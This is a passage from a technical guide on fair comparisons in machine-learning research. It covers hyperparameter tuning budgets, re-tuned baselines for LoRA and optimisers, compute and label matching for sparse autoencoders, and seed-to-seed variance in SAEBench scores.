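| Trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.732 | 0.736 |
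| Method B | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.762 |

A is better for someone who will try one or two settings, and B for someone who will try three or more. A flat curve like A's also means a method is easy to use. If B's inventor gave B five trials and A only one, the paper would report a lead of 0.042, but the lead is 0.026 when both get five trials.

Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing between logistic regression and a convolutional network on a task that sorts sentences into five levels of sentiment. Each method had 50 random trials. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did for larger ones. They also compared ways of using ELMo under different time budgets. With less than two hours, simple word vectors without ELMo worked best. With between six hours and a day, using ELMo unchanged worked best, and with ten days, fine-tuning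 it did.

The curves are estimates, and they are unreliable when there are few trials. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula is biased toward low estimates, because it can draw the same trial twice. Averaging the higher score over all ten pairs of different trials gives 0.730 for A and 0.734 for B at n = 2, which reverses their order. With only five trials, the crossing point in the table means little.

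Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, showed that the problem persists with more trials. They compared two kinds of neural text classifier using two samples of 25 trials each, and one classifier overtook the other in only one of the samples. They propose putting a confidence band around the curve. If a share F of all settings scores at most y, then the best of k random trials scores at most y with probability Fᵏ, so a band around F gives a band around the curve. They tentatively grade the evidence by what holds over a good part of the range: weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap. By this rule, 48 trials per method gave strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor at every budget.

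### Gains that shrank after re-tuning

Metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, is a well-known case of neglected baselines. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-examined the field's reported progress. Many papers had claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006, and nearly 50% over the triplet loss, another older objective.

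Some of the low baseline scores seemed to come from a single 2016 paper. Its implementation used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images, so a batch of 32 gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet loss's main setting, the margin, to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers kept citing the low numbers instead of running the old losses themselves. Some also gave the new method a better network to start from. Most had no validation set, so they tracked accuracy on the test data during training and reported the highest value, which selects for noise in the evaluation.

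Musgrave and colleagues tested every loss with the same network and image processing. They tuned each with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to pick the next settings, and averaged ten runs with the best settings. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

| Training objective | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Products (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
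| None (network before metric learning) | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Best newer loss | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

The contrastive loss scored highest on birds. On cars and products, the best newer losses scored 3 to 4 points higher than it did, a relative gain of 4 to 5%. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend since 2006 as relatively flat. That is a little harsh, because the leads on cars and products are much larger than the confidence intervals, but the results did not show the doubling of accuracy that had been claimed.

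A close modern equivalent concerns LoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models that keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it. Researchers have published many variants that they say improve on LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the small matrices.

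They then tuned LoRA and nine variants themselves. The following accuracies are for LoRA and one variant, PiSSA, on math problems, using the model Gemma 3 1B and a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.00063 | 0.0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (%) | 9.1 | 17.5 | **20.5** | 19.8 |
| PiSSA (%) | 13.7 | **20.7** | 19.1 | 15.5 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods would report that PiSSA improves accuracy by half. At 0.0011, PiSSA would look clearly worse. When each method uses its best rate, the two differ by 0.2 points, which is well within the variation between runs. On another model, Qwen3 0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other.

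Lee and colleagues also explain why the best learning rates differ. The more sharply the training loss curves around the starting point, the lower the learning rate has to be. On Qwen3, PiSSA's starting point had about ten times the curvature of LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower. Using identical settings for both methods therefore favours whichever one suits those settings. Lee and colleagues leave open the possibility that a variant can beat LoRA. They point to LoRA-One, whose developers reported a lead of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates.

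Re-tuning the baseline has also shrunk the claimed advantages of new optimisers, which update a model's weights during training. Developers of new optimisers often claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning just the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times. The paper on the optimiser Soap, one of the few to tune AdamW separately, had also made the most accurate claim.

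A good method can still beat well-tuned baselines. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) adopts the same baseline setting for models of 1.2 billion parameters, where the optimiser Muon gained about 10% over AdamW. A new version of Muon gained 20 to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. Careful studies can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also compares 11 optimisers, but two others beat Muon in its tests. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because that study did its most thorough tuning with much smaller batches.

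### Signs of an under-tuned baseline

Readers can rarely rerun a baseline, but they can look for signs of neglect and ask for the missing information.

| Sign | Disclosure that settles it |
|---|---|
| The baseline's scores come from an older paper | The baseline's score in the new paper's own code, next to the published score |
| The baseline uses its default learning rate, or all methods share one | Each method's score at every rate tried, with the best rate inside the range and not at its edge |
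| The baseline's sparsity penalty comes from an earlier experiment | A new sweep of the penalty, with the L0 that each SAE actually reached |
| The baseline is a public SAE trained on other data | An SAE of the old design trained on the new paper's data, next to the public one |

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE in SAEBench on the same data, which rules out many other explanations for a difference in scores, but they also used the same learning rate, 0.0003, for all of them. If some architectures work better at another rate, as PiSSA does, the ranking of architectures with similar scores could change.

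When a paper's baselines aren't matched to the new method, it can sometimes address the problem by claiming less. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applies an SAE to a model of how diseases develop over people's lives. The SAE had an average of 18.3 active latents, while the simpler sparse methods had about 14 active units. The researchers had matched those methods to an earlier SAE and didn't change the settings for the new one. The paper reports both numbers and states that its comparisons don't establish superiority at equal sparsity.

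Using public SAEs as baselines avoids the expense of training new ones. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) cite this expense as their reason for releasing Gemma Scope, a suite of JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Gemma Scope is a sensible resource for studying those models, but if it is the only baseline for a new SAE, any difference could come from the design, the training text or the length of training. The new SAE also has an advantage if researchers score both on the kind of text they used to train it. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope but reported its results separately from those of the SAEs they had trained themselves.

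A published list of settings can also show unequal effort. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists its full search for a small Pythia model, which covered six values of k for TopK, five penalties for the ReLU SAE's L1 loss, and 12 combinations for an elastic-net SAE, which has two penalties. The TopK and ReLU SAEs got one try per sparsity level, because each value of k or of the L1 penalty produces a different level. The elastic-net SAE got roughly four, because it had four values of its second penalty for each value of the first. That is a bigger difference than the raw counts of 12 and five suggest. If someone kept the best of each four, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would raise the elastic-net SAE's whole curve by about 0.010.

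Papers used to rarely report how they searched for their settings. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and only 8% gave the ranges searched. Without the number of trials, a reader can't estimate how much of a method's lead comes from picking the best of many trials.

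### When authors can't tune every rival

A fair comparison gives every method the same tuning budget, with the same number of trials, the same kind of search and the same validation data. It doesn't require finding the best possible version of each method. Authors often object that they can't afford to tune every baseline, but they can cut the cost by choosing fewer, such as the strongest SAE and two simple methods, and tuning those properly.

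Researchers can also focus their tuning on the settings that matter. Lee and colleagues found that tuning only PiSSA's batch size, with the learning rate fixed at 0.00002, gave an accuracy of at most 16.1%, while tuning only the learning rate gave about 20.6% at any of three batch sizes. Wen and colleagues tuned every setting on small models, identified those whose best values changed with scale, and re-tuned only those on larger models, which for Muon meant only the learning rate.

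If the tuning budgets can't be equal, the baseline should get the larger one. As Dodge and colleagues point out, a method that wins with a small budget would still win with a bigger one. If a new SAE tuned with five trials beats a baseline tuned with twenty, the result can therefore support a claim of superiority. If the SAE has the larger budget and wins, the extra tuning may be the reason, so the result can't support that claim.

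However, giving two methods the same number of trials doesn't guarantee them the same chance of finding good settings. Suppose 20% of the settings in one method's search range work well, but only 5% in another's. Ten random trials find at least one good setting with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89 for the first method and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40 for the second. An author could therefore handicap a baseline by giving it a needlessly wide range. Older methods may also have an advantage, because years of use have taught researchers where to search. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, warns that a new optimiser can be at a disadvantage when it is run with AdamW's settings.

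Trials can also take very different amounts of time. In Dodge and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the convolutional network took 39 seconds to train on a GPU, and logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, so an equal number of trials gives the network about 25 times as much training time. Some methods have almost nothing to tune. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a search over six learning rates and four sparsity penalties for its SAEs, but one of its baselines is PCA, which has neither. The paper instead matches the amount of data, training every method on 100 million examples.

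One solution is to treat tuning as part of the method. The AlgoPerf competition for training algorithms, which *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses, has separate rules for entries that need outside tuning and entries that tune themselves. An interpretability paper could similarly fix one procedure for choosing settings and report whatever settings it produces on each new model.

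No rule accounts for the informal trials researchers run while inventing a method. They may have rejected dozens of versions before the official search began, often after looking at the same benchmark. Testing on a model and data they never used during development gives some protection, because choices that only fit the old benchmark won't help there.

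## Matching compute, data and labels

Even when two methods have been tuned equally, one may have used far more computation, training data or labelled examples than the other. A reviewer should check how much of each resource the methods used and which amounts were held equal.

| Resource | What to count |
|---|---|
| Training data | Tokens whose activations the method trains on |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations during training |
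| Size | Latents, and the parameters they require |
| Cost of use | Operations per token after training |
| Labels | Examples that a person or model marked for a concept, including those used to pick latents |
| Judge calls | Requests to a language model that describes or scores latents |

A comparison cannot always match compute, data and number of latents at once. Suppose a new SAE needs twice as many operations per latent as an old one, and both train on the same tokens. With the same number of latents, the new SAE uses twice the compute, and with the same compute, it has half as many latents. Matching compute is more useful if the user is short of computing time, and matching the number of latents is more useful if the user is short of time to inspect them.

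### The cost of training an SAE

Let d be the number of entries in an activation and M the number of latents. The encoder and the decoder each have a matrix with d × M entries. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, or 2dM operations.

Training needs six of these products per token. The forward pass has two, one for each matrix. The backward pass has four, because for each matrix it computes how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the matrix's input. So

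Training operations per token ≈ 6 × 2dM = 12dM

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, d is 2,304, so an SAE with 65,536 latents needs 12 × 2,304 × 65,536, or about 1.8 × 10⁹, operations per token. Over 500 million tokens, that is about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. An SAE with 16,384 latents needs a quarter as many, about 2.3 × 10¹⁷.

The formula assumes dense code, which multiplies by every entry even when most latents are zero. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the inactive latents everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, which must compute every latent to determine which are active. That leaves 2dM of the 12dM, so compute can fall by nearly a factor of six. If a paper uses such code for its new SAE and dense code for the baseline, the new SAE will train faster for reasons unrelated to its design.

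The formula also leaves out the compute the language model uses to produce the activations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, and the layers of Gemma 2 2B up to layer 12 have about a billion parameters, so producing one activation takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations, slightly more than training the wider SAE on it. If each SAE needs its own activations, the wider SAE takes only about one and a half times as much compute in total as the narrower one. If both train on the same stored activations, they share the language model's compute, and the wider SAE takes four times as much compute to train.

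### Comparing SAEs of different widths

A researcher comparing the same two widths can match at least three different things. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small until the SAEs stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as M^0.6. The last row below uses this finding and is based on the assumption that 500 million tokens are enough for the narrower SAE.

| Held equal | Tokens for 16,384 latents | Tokens for 65,536 latents | Operations (narrower; wider) |
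|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 500 million | 500 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁷; 9.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Operations | 2 billion | 500 million | 9.1 × 10¹⁷; 9.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Closeness to convergence | 500 million | 1.15 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁷; 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |

SAEBench trained SAEs of different widths on the same number of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that compute therefore grew in proportion to width, so their SAEs with 65,000 latents used 16 times as much as those with 4,000. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose with width, and the additional compute could explain some of that rise. It is probably not the main cause, because their SAEs with 16,000 latents reached most of their final performance on many metrics by 50 million tokens, a tenth of the way through training.

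Most architectures got worse on absorption and SCR as width increased. The wider SAEs were trained with more compute than the narrower ones, so having less compute can't be the reason. But they may still have been further from convergence, as the last row of the table suggests. Training the wide SAEs for longer and checking whether absorption falls would test this.

Matching operations has a different problem. Gao and colleagues found that the lowest reconstruction error they could reach followed a power law in the compute budget. They warn, however, that comparing errors across widths is unfair, because a wider SAE has more latents to choose from for each token, which makes a low error easier to reach at the same L0. Seeking the lowest loss for a given budget makes sense for a language model because people use its predictions, but people who train an SAE mostly want its latents rather than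 its reconstruction.

They also fitted a formula for the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 after training to convergence, with n latents of which k are active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here L is the fraction of variance unexplained. The second term doesn't depend on n, so it is the error that would remain however wide the SAE became. The formula gives these values:

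| Latents (n) | Active latents (k) | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.419 |
| 524,288 | 32 | 0.375 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 0.374 |

Quadrupling an SAE's width, n, lowers the error about as much as doubling the number of active latents, k. For GPT-4, the tokens needed for convergence grew as n^0.65, so the wider SAE takes about ten times as many operations to train (4 × 4^0.65). Doubling k adds almost no computation to dense training but gives a reader twice as many latents to interpret on each token. If a paper reports an error of 0.375 against a baseline's 0.419, readers therefore need to know n, k and the training length to tell whether its design contributed to the improvement.

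### Designs with a different cost per latent

Some designs change how much compute each latent takes. A Gated SAE takes more compute to train than a ReLU SAE of the same width because its training loss includes a second reconstruction, which requires running the decoder twice. The extra compute doesn't come from the encoder, where the part that decides whether a latent is active and the part that estimates its strength share one large matrix.

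Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated that Gated SAEs take up to 50% more compute to train than ReLU SAEs, so they gave their ReLU baselines 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered at every site they tested in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the MLP-output and residual-stream sites in Gemma 7B. Since wider SAEs usually reconstruct better, the Gated SAEs would probably also do better at equal width.

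The compensation may have been too large. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, whose weights need no update, so it adds only two matrix products to the usual six. This increases compute by a third, so the baselines would have had about an eighth more compute than the Gated SAEs.

However, the appendix to the same paper lists 131,072 latents for most of the baselines and 196,608 for most of the Gated SAEs. This is probably a mistake, because the baselines have more latents in both the main text and a figure caption. If the appendix were right, the Gated SAEs would have had twice the baselines' training compute, and the comparison would be much weaker evidence for the design.

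Matching the methods on training time would have given yet another comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that training time usually rises by much less than 50%, because much of it is spent producing activations or reading them from disk.

The Switch SAE reduces the compute needed per latent by dividing its dictionary among several small SAEs, called experts. A router sends each activation to only one of them. With E experts, the training compute per token is about 12dM/E, plus a small amount for the router. For example, a Switch SAE with 65,536 latents in 16 experts uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary SAE with 4,096 latents.

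Its developers compared it with TopK SAEs in both ways. The Switch SAE reconstructed activations better at equal operations, where it had many more latents, but worse at equal width. One likely reason is that an expert can't use another expert's latents, so several experts may each learn a latent for the same feature. The design suits someone who wants a very wide dictionary but doesn't have the compute to train a dense one. For someone who can inspect only a fixed number of latents, the equal-width result matters more, and TopK did better there. Neither comparison accounts for memory, since a Switch SAE has to store all its latents even though it uses few of them on any token.

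### Spending more compute on each input

An ordinary SAE finds its latents in a single pass through the encoder. A slower alternative, sparse coding, searches for the best latent values separately for each activation. Given a dictionary D, it looks for values s that minimise

‖x − Ds‖² + λ Σ|sᵢ|

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) studied what is lost when the encoder finds latents in a single pass. They call this loss an amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the work of finding latents over all inputs instead of solving the problem anew for each one.

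They proved that the gap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions, even if a search could recover every feature. To see why, suppose feature 1 has strength 1. Its latent should equal 1 whether or not feature 2 is present. The encoder is linear up to its final step, so feature 2 must add zero to the input of latent 1. The same must hold for every pair of features, which would require as many independent measurements as there are features. An activation with fewer dimensions can't provide them. The proof concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse input, so an encoder may still do well on most inputs that occur in practice, as O'Neill and colleagues note.

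In their main synthetic test, 16 features shared 8 dimensions, and three were active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the latent values, the latents from sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than those from the SAE.

In another test, O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders to predict the true latent values directly. They compared the SAE's encoder with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have an additional hidden layer. The MLPs learned faster per training step and finished with higher scores. But when both used the same total number of operations, the MLPs did better only above a certain total, about 3 × 10¹⁴ in a larger version of the test with 1,000 features. Below that, the SAE's encoder did better.

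They then trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Each had 16,896 latents and was trained on 406 million tokens. The last row of the table comes from their formulas for the compute needed to use each method.

| | SAE | MLP encoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Median interpretability (F1) | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |
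| Operations per token, relative to the SAE | 1 | about 6 | about 100 |

The MLP encoder beat the SAE on all three scores, with a large gain in interpretability. But the comparison held tokens and width equal, while the MLP used about six times as much training compute. With that much compute, the SAE could have had about 100,000 latents or trained on about 2.4 billion tokens. Without a comparison to one of those SAEs, the result shows that a more powerful encoder can produce latents that are easier to describe, but not that such an encoder is the best use of the compute. The "minimal compute increases" described in the paper's abstract don't fit the GPT-2 test.

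Sparse coding used far more compute than either of the other two methods and was no easier to interpret than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor training, since they had not optimised the method for an experiment of this size.

A search can also change a comparison between two SAEs. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the dictionaries of their trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with a search, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ReLU dictionary. Much of the Gated SAE's lead therefore depends on using each SAE with its own encoder. Most people use SAEs this way, so the lead is real, but it would matter less to someone willing to run a search on every token.

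*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amortisation gap, the error caused by the encoder's limits, dominates all other sources of error. One reason to still prefer a simple encoder is that a language model has to read its own features quickly, so it may be unable to use a feature that takes a hundred steps of search to find. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider this an open question, while O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction to simple encoders is too strict, because the activations come from many layers of computation. A better score from a search is therefore good evidence about reconstruction but weaker evidence about what the model uses.

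### Labels as a resource

A probe needs labelled examples for every new concept. An SAE trains once, without labels, and a user can then search it for many concepts. In a comparison on a single concept, counting all the compute and data used to train the SAE is unfair to the SAE, but ignoring them is unfair to the probe. A more useful comparison estimates how many concepts someone needs before the SAE takes fewer resources overall than a separate probe for each concept.

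Let F be the one-off cost of the SAE, p the cost of a probe for one concept, and s the cost of finding and checking a latent for one concept. The SAE is cheaper when the number of concepts is greater than

F / (p − s)

Consider an SAE with 65,536 latents, under these assumptions:

- Training takes 12 hours on an A100, as it did for SAEs of similar size in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and an hour costs $2. That makes $24.
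- A language model describes every latent at 1 cent each, for $655.
- A probe needs 4,000 labelled examples per concept, the number that SAEBench uses to train its probes.
- A user finds a latent by searching the descriptions and checks it on 200 labelled examples.

The one-off cost F is then $679, nearly all of it for descriptions, and the SAE saves 3,800 labels per concept.

| Cost of one label | Saving per concept | Concepts needed |
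|---|---|---|
| $0.001 (language model) | $3.80 | 179 |
| $0.05 (person) | $190 | 4 |

The answer depends almost entirely on the price of a label and how many labels a probe needs. If 200 examples were enough to train an adequate probe, the saving would be zero, so the SAE would never pay for itself. Someone who downloads a public SAE with descriptions avoids nearly all of F and benefits from the first concept if p is greater than s.

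The calculation also assumes that the latent works as well as the probe. If the latent misses more cases, the user has to decide how much those errors matter. The calculation doesn't cover discovering unknown concepts.

The compute needed to monitor a single concept with an SAE depends on the type of SAE. A probe on Gemma 2 2B takes about 2d, or 4,608, operations per token. A JumpReLU latent takes about the same, because its value depends only on its own encoder row and threshold. A TopK SAE has to compute all its latents to find the k largest, which takes 2dM operations, or about 300 million at a width of 65,536.

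### When labels choose the latents

Papers often describe an SAE as unsupervised and then use labels to pick its latents. In SAEBench's sparse probing, for example, the SAE is trained without labels, but Karvonen and colleagues use labelled examples to choose its latents and fit the probe, so the detector is supervised. The fair baseline is logistic regression trained on the same labelled examples. AxBench also has a version of its SAE method that uses labels to select latents.

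If a user picks a latent only from its written description, the detector uses no labels for the concept. The natural comparison is with another method that uses no labels, such as asking a language model whether each text contains the concept. Comparing the latent with a probe trained on 4,000 labeled examples is still informative, but any difference in performance reflects the labels as well as the SAE.

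Selection from a large dictionary also makes lucky matches likely. Suppose a researcher has 20 labelled texts, half of them positive, and each of the 65,536 latents predicts the labels by independent coin tosses. A given latent gets at least 18 right with probability

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

About 13 useless latents would therefore reach an accuracy of 90% or more. The true number will differ because real latents aren't independent coin tosses, but a selected latent always needs a test on new examples. With 200 texts, luck alone would almost never produce an accuracy of 90%.

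But choosing one latent from a list takes fewer labels than fitting 2,304 weights, so an SAE could beat logistic regression with 20 labeled examples and lose to it with 4,000. A paper that claims an SAE saves labels should report accuracy at several training set sizes, and count the examples used to choose the latent.

To measure automated interpretability, SAEBench has a language model describe and score 1,000 latents per SAE, which takes at least 2,000 requests. If a new method uses a stronger model to write its descriptions, or shows that model more passages, its score may rise even if its latents are no clearer. The new and old methods should therefore use the same model, the same prompt and the same number of passages.

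### What a reviewer needs to redo the matching

A paper can't run every possible matched comparison, but it can publish enough for readers to estimate the missing ones:

- **Size.** The activation dimension, the number of latents and the share that are dead. In O'Neill and colleagues' test, 22% of the MLP's latents were dead but only 11% of the SAE's, so equal widths left about 13,200 and 15,000 working latents.
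- **Data.** The number of training tokens, and how many of them are repeats.
- **Training compute.** The operations per token for each method, including extra passes such as the Gated SAE's second reconstruction, and whether the code skips inactive latents. Hours and hardware are useful additions.
- **Activations.** Whether the methods shared stored activations, and whether the reported cost includes producing them.
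- **Cost of use.** The operations needed to compute one latent and to compute all of them, with the number of steps if the method searches.
- **Labels.** Separate counts for training, choosing latents, setting thresholds or steering strengths, and testing, along with who or what did the labelling.
- **Judge calls.** The model, the prompt, the number of passages per description and the total number of requests.
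- **Scores during training.** Results at several token counts, so that a reader can compare methods at equal tokens or equal operations.

Scores from the middle of a run can understate what a shorter run would have achieved. SAEBench, for example, lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training tokens, so a checkpoint from halfway through hasn't had that decay. If a conclusion depends on an equal-compute comparison, researchers should train the less compute-intensive method to its full compute budget with its own learning-rate schedule.

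## Repeating the comparison over seeds, layers, models and datasets

Even when a new SAE beats a well-tuned baseline with equal compute, its lead may come from one lucky run or from the one layer tested. A reviewer should ask which changes to the experiment could reverse the result, and whether the paper reports testing them.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Claim that needs the check |
|---|---|---|
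| Evaluation seed | The trained SAE | These two SAEs really score differently |
| Training seed | The design, the data and the site | The design is better, and not just this one copy of it |
| Layer | The model | The method works throughout the model |
| Model | The method | The method works on language models in general |
| Dataset | The method and the model | The method works on more than one kind of text |

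One kind of repetition can't replace another. Scoring an SAE ten times gives a precise score for that SAE, but doesn't show how the score would change if someone trained it again.

### Scoring the same SAE again

Chanin ran the SAEBench evaluations five times on a public Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and takes activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each run used a new seed and recomputed everything. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in the scores came from the evaluation, for example from which latents it sampled or how the judge model answered.

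| Score | Mean | Standard deviation (s) | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must be, with one evaluation each, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. If both SAEs are equally good and each score has variance σ², the difference between the scores has variance 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 × σ. If a researcher knew σ exactly, 95% of such differences would fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ. But s is only an estimate from five runs, and the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom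 allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

Smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For automated interpretability, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.004, or about 0.016. If a paper reports 0.85 for its new SAE and 0.84 for the old one, with one evaluation each, the gap of 0.01 is below the threshold and could easily be noise. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the threshold is 0.083, nearly as large as the average score.

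Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. With S evaluations per SAE, the threshold is t × √(2/S) × s, where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is 2.27 s for three evaluations and 1.46 s for five. The text of Chanin's paper gives roughly 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which are too low according to the paper's own formula.

The noise also differs between SAEs. Chanin says it varies by up to about twofold, but some of the detailed results vary much more. With 20 latents removed, TPP's standard deviation was 0.021 on a smaller Gemma SAE and 0.001 on an SAE for GPT-2 small, so authors should measure s on their own SAEs. Most SAEBench evaluations take less than 40 minutes on an H100 GPU, which makes five repeats practical.

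A difference above the threshold shows only that these two SAEs score differently on this test, because the formula leaves out variation from retraining or using another layer, model or set of texts. A difference below the threshold doesn't show that two SAEs are equal, because one evaluation of each would usually fail to detect a real gain of 0.01 in automated interpretability.

### Training the SAE again

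To measure the effect of retraining, Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The variants differed only in how many sizes of nested dictionary they drew at random at each training step (one, two, three or four). This is typical of the small design choices that researchers use benchmarks to settle. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, scored nine checkpoints from each of the 12 runs on 34 metrics, and split the variance of each metric into three parts:

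Variant's share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

V_variant is the variance between the four variants' average scores. V_seed is the average variance between seeds of the same variant, and V_checkpoint is the average variance within a single training run. When Chanin simulated pure noise, V_variant's share of the total variance exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so a share above 0.20 is good evidence that a metric separates the variants.

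Only seven of the 34 metrics reached the threshold: explained variance, mean squared error, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the share of latents that ever activate, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL's main score. The first three measure almost the same thing, so the seven metrics provide fewer than seven separate signals. The table compares some metrics that passed with some that failed.

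| Metric | Variant (%) | Training seed (%) | Checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27 | 8 | 65 |
| RAVEL, main score | 25 | 26 | 49 |
| Automated interpretability | 16 | 11 | 72 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9 | 45 | 46 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5 | 71 | 24 |

On sparse probing with one latent, the training seed accounts for 71% of the variance and the variant for 5%. A researcher who trained each variant once and compared them on this metric would mostly be comparing seeds. The checkpoint column includes real improvement during training as well as jitter, so the variant's share is an underestimate for metrics that rise steadily, such as explained variance.

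On nine metrics, including SCR at N = 10 and sparse probing at k = 1, each of the three seeds had a different winner. That count alone is weak evidence of unreliability, because chance would produce more such metrics. If each seed's winner were drawn at random from the four variants, all three would differ with probability 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. Chanin accordingly treats the nine metrics as an illustration and bases the argument on the variance shares.

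The low shares may also mean that the four variants are almost equally good, and so would be hard to separate even with a perfect metric. The metrics agreed more when the SAEs differed more. The average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44 across BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with k = 50 and k = 100, compared with 0.08 across the Matryoshka variants. One training run per design may be enough to detect a large difference, but a claim about a small design change needs several.

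### Whether individual latents recur

Two training runs can produce similar scores from quite different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed for the starting weights. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of another, just as the recovery score pairs latents with true features, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

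By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. Among nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

The overlap in latents between seeds was higher for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Longer training raised it, while adding latents or raising k lowered it. A comparison meant to show that one design gives more reproducible latents therefore has to match width, sparsity and training length, as it would for reconstruction.

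Many of the latents that did not recur still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents. A single training run evidently misses many directions that people could describe. This matters for claims about particular features, but a claim that a design has higher average scores requires only that the scores recur.

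Public collections of SAEs may not help with this check. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same random seed. Latents in the SAEs for neighbouring layers could therefore be similar partly because the SAEs had the same starting point.

### Moving to another model

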